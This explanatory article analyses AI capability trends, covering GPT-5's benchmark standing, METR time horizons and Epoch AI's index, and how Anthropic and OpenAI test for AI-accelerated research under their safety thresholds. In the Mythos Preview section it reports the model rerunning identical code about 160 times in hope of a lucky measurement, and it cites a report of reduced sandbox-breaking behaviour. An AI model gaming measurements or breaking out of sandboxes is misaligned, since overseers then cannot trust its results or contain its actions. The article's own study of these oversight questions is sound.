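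Some of the disappointment did come from test results. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set, and Grok 4 scored 16%. Wildeford also found GPT-5 about level with its rivals on GPQA Diamond, but its gain on FrontierMath was in line with the trend.

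Broader measures put GPT-5 close to where earlier progress would have led one to expect. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its original figure for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, and 877 days separate the two releases. With a doubling every 196 days, METR's long-term rate, GPT-5 should have reached about

$$5.4 \times 2^{877/196} \approx 120\ \text{minutes,}$$

a little less than it did. METR's progress report for that summer even suggested that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

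On the ECI, GPT-5 scores 150.0, and Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models passes through 150.1 on its release date. They agree partly because the line was fitted to data that included GPT-5 and later models. A fairer check is a least-squares line fitted only to the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5, which predicts 150.5. With so few models, though, the 95% range for the prediction runs from about 145 to 156, so GPT-5 could have scored several points lower without contradicting the earlier trend. Epoch AI sets GPT-5's score at 150 by definition, but this doesn't affect whether the model falls on a straight line.

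The first premise is therefore false for GPT-5. The impression of a stall poorly reflected the model's overall capability, even if complaints about particular tasks were accurate.

### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in pre-training to continue the pattern. The name "GPT-5" may have led people to expect another 100-fold increase.

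Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's run used less.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better investment. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, could match that performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent \$200 million on pre-training and \$2 million on post-training could get an equally good model for \$20 million and \$2 million, about a ninth of the original total.

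OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, while facing pressure from competitors to release something. GPT-5 may therefore have been the best model OpenAI could finish by August 2025, but it didn't show what a larger training run could achieve.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025, so a smaller final run doesn't mean that the company made less effort overall. Much of that spending goes to experiments, which don't count towards the compute of the final run.

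Sceptics still have a narrower point, which is that returns from more pre-training alone looked poor in early 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 5 ECI points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But this is evidence about one method of improving models, and developers had found another.

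Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that developers couldn't keep increasing post-training compute at the same pace for much more than a year, because it would soon take up a large share of the whole training budget. This was a better reason to expect a slowdown than the reaction to GPT-5, because Epoch AI identified a source of progress that might run out and said roughly when.

### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 or o3

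Whether GPT-5 was a large step depends on which model it is compared with. The table gives Ho and colleagues' estimates from a version of their analysis that includes pre-2023 models.

| Model | Estimated capability | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 1.01 | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 1.76 | 0.14 |
| o1, December 2024 | 2.26 | 0.50 |
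| o3, April 2025 | 2.48 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.61 | 0.13 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose by 0.99 units, 1.6 times the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues describe the later rise as possibly twice as large as the earlier one. But only 0.13 of the 0.99 units came with GPT-5 itself, so someone who switched from o3 to GPT-5 got about an eighth of the improvement that someone switching directly from GPT-4 got.

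GPT-5 impressed people less than GPT-4, and Ho and colleagues think the many releases between the two may be part of the reason. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, but after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the leader changed 17 times, and a model typically held the lead for about seven weeks.

There may also have been a threshold effect. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that GPT-3.5 was useful mainly as a proof of concept, while GPT-4 was good enough for companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley to build into their products. An improvement that makes a tool usable for the first time can feel larger than a later improvement of the same size.

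The comparison with GPT-3 is uncertain, however, because Ho and colleagues had only a few models from 2019 to 2023 and warn that their estimates for these are especially unreliable. The two steps would be equal if GPT-3's true capability were 0.63 instead of 1.01. Calling one step "twice as large" also assumes that equal distances on this scale are equal gains.

Time horizons give an even less settled answer. Epoch AI calculated from METR's original figures that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On this measure GPT-4 was the bigger step. In January 2026, METR retested both later models on its expanded task set, lowering GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raising GPT-5 from 138 to 214. The second step then becomes

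$$\frac{214}{3.5} \approx 61\text{-fold,}$$

and the first shrinks to about 23-fold if GPT-3's old figure still holds. The order of the two steps has reversed, although none of the models changed. METR didn't retest GPT-3, so this can't establish that GPT-5 was the bigger step, but it does make a confident claim that GPT-5 was the smaller one hard to defend.

### One point against ten

Suppose that ten quarterly releases lie around a line that rises 14 points a year, and the eleventh scores 4 points below the line. If we number the releases from 1 to 11, their average position is 6. Adding the eleventh release changes the least-squares slope by

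$$\frac{(11-6)\times(-4)}{\sum_{i=1}^{11}(i-6)^2} = \frac{-20}{110} \approx -0.18\ \text{points a quarter,}$$

or about −0.7 points a year. The fitted slope drops from 14 to about 13.3. To bring it down to zero, the eleventh release would have to score 77 points below the line, which is more than twice the whole rise across the first ten releases.

This shows why one weak model can't cancel a long trend, but not that progress is continuing. If progress stopped after the tenth release, four more releases with the same score would still leave a fitted slope of about 10.6 points a year. A line through the whole history changes slowly because most of its points are old. Comparing new releases with what the old line predicted is therefore a better way to detect a stall than waiting for the fitted slope to fall.

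The releases after GPT-5 show the risk of reacting too early. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro raised the best ECI score by only 0.3 points, leaving it about 2 points below Epoch AI's trend line. That would have seemed to confirm any claim made in August that progress had stalled. But Gemini 3 Pro was only 1 point below the line in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro was back on it in December with 155.1. By June 2026, the best score had reached 162.5.

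The time horizons METR measured also continued to rise. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is between the values predicted by its seven-month and four-month doubling times. In the January table, Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months after GPT-5, has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, about 1.5 times GPT-5's.

### From the trend to one system

People also make the opposite inference, from a rising trend to what the next model must be able to do. Even a steady trend gives only a range for a single release. Take the ten quarterly releases again, and suppose that they scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% prediction range for the eleventh extends on either side of the line by

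$$2.31 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{(11-5.5)^2}{82.5}} \approx 4.2\ \text{points.}$$

The factor 2.31 comes from Student's $t$-distribution, which accounts for estimating the scatter from so few points. Under the square root, the 1 represents the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms represent uncertainty about the line's height and slope. At 14 points a year, 4.2 points is more than three months of progress. The release that fell 4 points below the line was just inside the range, so its score was unusual but compatible with steady progress.

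Epoch AI also accounts for uncertainty in the ECI scores themselves by refitting its trend to 500 resampled versions of the index. Its 90% range for a record-setting model widens over time, from about 6 points at GPT-5's release date to 10 points on 1 January 2027 (166.2 to 176.4). The trend includes only record-setting models, so an ordinary release will often fall below the range.

METR uses ranges like this to judge how dangerous upcoming models might be. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave 13 hours 25 minutes as an upper estimate of the horizon OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large training run could break the trend, and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

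Predicting a particular skill is harder than predicting an overall score. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula used by Ho and colleagues explains an average of 71% of the variance in scores. If models' scores on such a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of

$$20 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.71} \approx 11\ \text{points.}$$

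A model whose overall capability is known exactly could still score 20 points higher or lower than predicted.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a real example. The June 2025 version scored 145.8 on the ECI, more than 8 points above the extended trend for non-reasoning models and within 2 points of the faster trend for reasoning models. It scored 2.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4, so at five ECI points per doubling of time horizon, its horizon should have been about 1.5 times as long. But LessWrong user tdko reported that METR had measured a time horizon of only 39 minutes for Gemini, compared with about 80 for Opus 4. That is roughly a third of the two hours expected from its ECI score.

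The same user pointed out that Gemini had never done especially well on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. A buyer choosing a model for long programming tasks would have learned more from Gemini's SWE-bench results than from its place in the general trend. Ho and colleagues found the reverse pattern on GeoBench, a benchmark involving images, where Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short.

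An AI system that can do one long task may still fail at another that people find easier. METR notes that AI agents could solve many hour-long programming problems in its tests but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in their own field.

### When one release should change minds

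A single release is a good reason to revise a trend if its result is far outside the predicted range, other measures agree, and later models repeat it. OpenAI's o1 met these conditions. When it came out in December 2024, it scored 142.7, while Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models predicted 134.3, with a 90% range from 129.0 to 139.2.

That range is based partly on models released after o1, but o1 is also well outside the range from a line fitted only to the seven non-reasoning records up to October 2024. That line predicts 132.6 for o1's release date, about 10 points too low. The earlier o1-mini was the first reasoning model to set a record, but its score was within the range for its date, so it didn't by itself establish a break from the trend.

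Results from other developers' models soon confirmed the change. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the upper limit of the old range in January 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded it in February with a score of 141.8. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's mathematics index also began rising faster, although WeirdML scores didn't. Later apparent leaps, such as Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, need the same checks.

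Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows why a low score needs to be repeated in other releases before it suggests that the trend has slowed. It scored 133.0 in April 2025, 12 points below the trend line for reasoning records and far outside that line's range. Ten days later, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1. Llama 4 was a setback for Meta, but other developers were still advancing the frontier.

In the quarterly example, a complete halt would put the eleventh release 3.5 points below the old line, within its 95% range of 4.2 points. The twelfth would be 7 points below, outside its range of 4.4. If two successive releases each fell 4 points short, both would be within their own ranges, but their average would be outside its range of about 3.5 points, so the two together are stronger evidence of a slowdown than one alone. This assumes that their errors are independent, which may not be true if the same developer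 made both or if both took the same flawed test.

Faster detection brings more false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress to see how soon a program could notice a doubling of its speed. With a moderate amount of noise and an acceleration affecting all models, it took two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the program still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real acceleration and that the program never misses one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

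$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.38} \approx 23\%.$$

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

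## Safety thresholds that depend on the pace of progress

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that AI systems will take over AI research and speed up the development of their successors, perhaps faster than people can supervise. For this risk, each company's safety policy has one threshold for what a single model can do and another for how fast models improve.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress by automating AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress.

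OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for self-improvement. The High threshold is based on how much a model helps OpenAI's staff. The Critical threshold has one condition on the model's level of capability and another on the pace of progress.

| | Level of one model | Help to staff | Pace of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers | | AI progress accelerates dramatically, such as by doubling, because of automated research |
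| OpenAI | Is a superhuman research scientist (Critical) | Equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 (High) | A generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months (Critical) |

Crossing OpenAI's High threshold requires stronger security, and crossing its Critical threshold requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic must say whether a model crosses its threshold and how that affects the overall risk. It separates the plans it will carry out regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

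Anthropic's wording dates from version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 2 April 2026. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists two later versions, up to May, which mainly changed the rules on external review and on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons a security incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Neither reason concerns self-improvement. OpenAI's public position on that is that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks,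 urges to set global rules*.

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. On Epoch AI's public index, o3 scores 4.4 points higher than o1. Gaining 4.4 points every 20 weeks amounts to about 11 points a year, and gaining them every four weeks amounts to about 57. OpenAI's threshold is therefore a fivefold increase in pace, much higher than Anthropic's, which requires only a doubling.

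That conversion requires choices that the framework leaves open. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months" and gives no way to tell when two steps are equal. The essay proposes halting development when an independent body measures a model's time horizon at more than two months. Evaluators could apply this threshold to a single model because it depends on the model's level of capability rather than the pace of progress. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and in May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

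### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026. The company had used automated research tasks to show that earlier models fell short of the threshold, but Mythos Preview exceeded the top human performance level on all of them, so the tasks could not show that it fell short. Anthropic instead relied mainly on everyday use, in which the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

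In one of the failures the card describes, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its harness. An outside test suggested a real improvement over the previous model. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two.

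Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It combines scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with the public ECI.

Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its own models and keeps only the models that advance its frontier. It then chooses a breakpoint and fits separate lines before and after it. With the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, the ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

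Most of the benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty.

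The company treats the slope ratio as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If progress hasn't accelerated at all, AI can't have accelerated it. If it has, someone has to find out why, because more staff or more computing power could have the same effect. The rule-out works only if nothing else has slowed progress down. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of research while a shortage of chips and longer safety reviews reduce it by 40%. The observed ratio is then

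$$2 \times 0.6 = 1.2,$$

which looks like a small acceleration even though AI has caused a doubling.

### Why one model gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3

A simplified series shows why the choice of breakpoint matters so much. Suppose nine quarterly releases rise steadily at 13.6 points a year, and the tenth lands 5.8 points above their trend line. The 13.6 and 5.8 are Anthropic's figures for its earlier trend and for Mythos Preview's distance above it, though its real releases were less regular.

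A single least-squares line through all ten releases has a slope of 14.9 points a year, only 9% steeper than before. With a break at the ninth release, the later line connects just two models. The tenth gains 3.4 points from the old trend and 5.8 from the jump, so the later slope is

$$4 \times (3.4 + 5.8) = 36.8\ \text{points a year}$$

and the slope ratio is 2.7. Moving the break back brings ordinary releases into the later line and makes it less steep.

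| Breakpoint | Models in the later line | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth release | 2 | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| Eighth release | 3 | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| Seventh release | 4 | 20.6 | 1.5 |

In general, if the series rises $b$ points between releases and only the last one deviates, landing $\delta$ points above the line, the ratio with $k$ releases after the breakpoint is

$$1 + \frac{6\,\delta}{b\,(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

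Anthropic's chart shows the same effect. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The same model causes the increase in both cases.

The ratio also depends on the time between releases. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after it released Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old line, Mythos Preview gained about 8.1 points in those 61 days, or 48 points a year, which gives a ratio of 3.6. If Mythos Preview had come six months after Opus 4.6 and still been 5.8 points above the old line, the ratio would have been 1.9. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Measuring from the public release of Opus 4.6 to that date would raise the ratio above 11.

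The test gives good evidence that Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend, but it can't establish a new rate of progress, because a one-time jump of 5.8 points fits the results as well as a lasting acceleration.

Outsiders have also questioned the size of the jump. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale, where the jump looked less impressive. The conversion may contain errors, since the converted score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. Anthropic may have worked harder on skills that its internal benchmarks measure, which would raise its models' AECI values more than their public scores. The public index, which has risen steadily since late 2024, can't show how large the jump was, because it covers every developer and leaves out Mythos Preview.

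### Four reasons for denying an AI-caused doubling

Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upwards, and gives four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress:

1. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they had made them without significant help from AI.
2. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help that earlier models gave, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will do for later ones.
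3. Staff reported large gains in productivity, but these don't turn into equal gains in the pace of research.
4. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller or different from what people had first thought.

Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers have to trust the company's account of the advances and their causes. The people interviewed may also underestimate how much AI contributed through routine work, such as writing code for experiments that didn't lead to an advance.

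The follow-up of early claims is useful but one-sided, as Anthropic partly admits. Checking only the claims of large contributions tends to lower the estimate, because it misses contributions that nobody noticed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. That still saves time and could speed up research even if the model has no ideas of its own.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

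### Four times the productivity, less than twice the pace

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. A geometric mean reduces the influence of very high answers. For answers of 1, 2, 8 and 16, the geometric mean is 4, while the ordinary average is 6.75. Self-reports like these are unreliable, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

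Even an accurate fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't make research four times as fast. Suppose that a project takes ten weeks, five for staff to write code and analyse results and five for computers to run the experiments. If the staff become four times as productive, their share drops to 1.25 weeks and the project takes 6.25 weeks. The pace has risen by a factor of

$$\frac{10}{6.25} = 1.6.$$

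Even if staff needed no time at all, the pace would only double. Researchers might use the saved time to design better experiments, which would raise this limit, but they would still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic also expects diminishing returns to research effort.

Anthropic combined the survey with an estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that the pace had risen by less than a factor of 2. A doubling would need a gain in productivity about ten times larger than the one it observed. It doesn't publish the formula, but a simple version is

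$$\text{pace multiplier} = u^{\varepsilon},$$

where $u$ is the productivity multiplier and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, a measure of how strongly the pace responds to productivity. If a doubling takes $u = 40$, then $\varepsilon \approx 0.19$, and a productivity multiplier of 4 raises the pace by a factor of only about 1.3.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a fourfold speed-up of staff would raise the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.75. In the same formula, this implies $\varepsilon \approx 0.40$, so doubling the pace would need a productivity multiplier of only 5.6. His estimate puts Anthropic close to its threshold, while the other puts it far below, although both start from the same fourfold gain. Better surveys couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about the elasticity.

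The survey and the slope ratio also use different baselines. Staff compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, but the earlier part of Anthropic's trend includes a period when staff already had AI assistants. If those assistants had doubled productivity, Mythos Preview doubled it again. That second doubling would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.1 with Anthropic's implied elasticity and 1.3 with Greenblatt's.

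Whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold depends on whether the threshold measures researchers' productivity or the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 of the policy described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explains that this could have been read as doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement. It took effect five days before the system card reported the fourfold productivity gain, which would have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading. Anthropic says the change clarified what it had always meant.

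An earlier version of Anthropic's policy measured pace differently. It set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or dramatically accelerating "the rate of effective scaling". In March 2025, the company split these into two thresholds. Mythos Preview might have come closer to the entry-level researcher threshold than to the current requirement of replacing the whole research staff, so whether it meets the threshold depends partly on which version of the policy applies.

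### Waiting for a model's successors

A model can change the pace of research only after researchers start using it, and the effect appears in the capability of later models. OpenAI's framework therefore calls its condition on the pace of progress a "lagging indicator" and its condition on a superhuman research scientist a "leading indicator".

Suppose a model enters use in January and immediately doubles the pace of research, from 13.6 points a year to 27.2. The slope up to that model is normal, so a slope-ratio test in January would not detect the acceleration. Its first successor comes out in July and scores 13.6 points higher, and the slope between the two models gives the correct ratio of 2. But if the January model's score were 3 points too high, the measured gain would be 10.6 points and the ratio 1.6. If its score were 3 points too low, the ratio would be 2.4.

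A second successor the following January narrows the range to between 1.8 and 2.2. By then, AI has been doubling the pace of research for a year. A threshold meant to give early warning of a feedback loop may therefore trigger only after the loop has gone through several rounds.

Developers can also delay evidence of progress by withholding models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has paused internal training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements slow releases. A pace test therefore needs the dates and scores of internal models.

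A level threshold doesn't have this delay, because a developer can test a model before using it widely. But it could miss a model that speeds up research a great deal without being able to replace most researchers, for example by being exceptionally good at one important task. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because it expects such a narrow ability to be obvious to its staff.

### From Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5.2

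The jump did not continue in Anthropic's next models. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual scatter, and Opus 4.8 also stayed on the old trend. These early results count against a general acceleration at Anthropic, and fit the explanation that Mythos Preview was above the line partly because it was a larger kind of model than the Opus series.

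However, they are weak evidence about Mythos Preview's effect on research. Anthropic's staff had used an early version for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, and most of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before they had access. The slope-ratio test also ignores both Opus models, because Anthropic keeps only models that advance the frontier and neither beat Mythos Preview's score. The test can therefore include a jump but leave out the later releases that returned to the old trend.

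In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 rose above that trend. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, but their uncertainty intervals overlap, so Opus 5 may not have advanced the frontier at all. The result is more informative about the Opus series, because an Opus model had reached the level of the Mythos class. Opus 5 was also the first Opus model developed after several months of internal access to Mythos models. Faster research with the help of Mythos could explain the result, but so could applying the methods behind Mythos to a smaller model.

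Later system cards reached similar conclusions in different words. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, remained well below the company's human researchers and that its ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". METR's testing was consistent with this. But a model that stays on trend isn't necessarily below the threshold, because the trend itself could be approaching it.

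For Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This addresses the threshold more directly, but it doesn't rule out a temporary doubling, a sustained acceleration with another cause, or a sustained acceleration from AI of less than 2×.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. METR and AISI tested the underlying model before release. The vulnerability scores show greater capability in one field, but not whether AI research has sped up or why.

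### How much of the acceleration to attribute to AI

METR's October assessment brings Anthropic close to its threshold. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, its slope ratio of 1.9 implies that the ratio due to AI alone is

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7.$$

The ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give 1.4 and 2.4, so a doubling is well within the range. But if AI caused only half of the acceleration, even the upper end would be 1.9, slightly short of a doubling.

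METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's view of productivity in April would suggest, since a fourfold gain implies a pace multiplier of about 1.3. Progress over those six months may explain part of the difference, because later models probably helped staff more. But with the same elasticity, a ratio of 1.7 would require a productivity multiplier of about 17. Either productivity has risen that much, or progress depends on it more strongly than Anthropic assumed, or METR has attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

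Whether AI's contribution amounts to a doubling of the pace of progress also depends on which years serve as the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to progress from 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's ECI slope had already risen from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived. Adding 9.5 points a year through AI multiplies a rate of 13.6 by 1.7, which is less than a doubling, but multiplies a rate of 6 by 2.6. These figures only illustrate the problem, because the two indices aren't directly comparable.

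## Writing a claim about progress that can fail

Someone who predicts that "AI progress will slow down" can nearly always find support for it later by choosing the right scale, models and baseline. The prediction can fail only if they choose these before the results come in.

### What to fix in advance

A testable claim about progress specifies seven things:

1. the scale and its version
2. the series of models, with a rule for which releases belong to it
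3. the test conditions, such as the harness, the compute budget and the number of attempts
4. the period
5. the rate to compare with
6. the smallest difference from that rate that counts
7. what happens if the test saturates, changes or ends.

The version matters because a correction can make a prediction come true without any new model. In March 2026, METR estimated that allowing for errors in its human task times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it couldn't rule out no change or changes about twice as large. A 20% increase would move an 80% horizon from 3 hours to 3.6, past a threshold of 3.5 hours. The tasks matter even more, since METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

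A recent estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up depended on which models were in the series. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR put it at 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae reports.

A claim should say whether the model must be released or its test result published by the last day of the period. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some. In September 2026, its public tracker still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

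A claim that sounds definite can still be ambiguous. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that this prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case less clear (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

A distant prediction also needs intermediate predictions, because without them it can't fail until its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions.

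A claim can meet all these requirements and still be impossible for outsiders to check. METR's assessment of Anthropic has a scale, a period, a baseline and a range of uncertainty, and four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to produce it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, and a sceptic quoted in the article objects that the report "is missing too much".

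Claims about when the frontier first reaches some level don't depend on whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains, but the rest of the list still applies to them.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose someone wants to know whether the ECI is still rising by 14 points a year or has slowed to 7. Assume that a new model comes out every two months and that each score differs from the trend by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. These assumptions are fairly realistic, since in Epoch AI's data reasoning models set 13 records in 21 months, and their scores scattered around the trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

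The standard error of a fitted slope is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, $t_i$ are the release dates in years and $\bar t$ is their average. Four releases over six months give

$$\frac{1.5}{0.37} \approx 4.0\ \text{points a year}$$

and seven releases over a year give

$$\frac{1.5}{0.88} \approx 1.7\ \text{points a year.}$$

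A simple rule is to conclude that progress has slowed if the fitted slope is below 10.5, halfway between the two rates. The last column of the table gives the chance that this rule picks the wrong rate.

| Releases | Months from first to last | Standard error, points a year | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6.4 | 29% |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 2.8 | 11% |
| 6 | 10 | 2.2 | 5% |
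| 7 | 12 | 1.7 | 2% |

After six months, the rule gives the wrong answer almost one time in five. After a year, it does so one time in fifty.

Waiting longer reduces the standard error more than testing more models does. Seven monthly releases over six months would still leave a standard error of 3.4 points a year, twice that of seven releases over a year. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Telling 14 points a year from 11 with about the same confidence would take 12 releases over 22 months.

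These calculations assume that the analyst knows how noisy the scores are. If the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same four releases, the 95% interval for the slope widens from about ±8 to about ±17 points a year. Errors that several models share are a worse problem. If a change to the index raises every later score, for example, adding more releases won't remove the distortion.

### Three common claims rewritten

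The table turns three common claims into versions that can fail. For the two that use the ECI, all scores should come from a single edition of the index.

| Common claim | Testable version | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is hitting a wall" | Take the highest-scoring new public model in each two-month period from January 2027 to February 2028. Their ECI scores rise by at most 7 points a year, half the earlier rate. | A fitted slope above 10.5 points a year |
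| "Progress is exponential" | From January 2027 to June 2028, the 50% horizon of record-setting public models doubles every four months on METR's November 2026 tasks. | A fitted doubling time longer than about five months |
| "This model is a leap" | The model's ECI score is above Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for its release date, and so is the next record from another developer. | Either score within or below its range |

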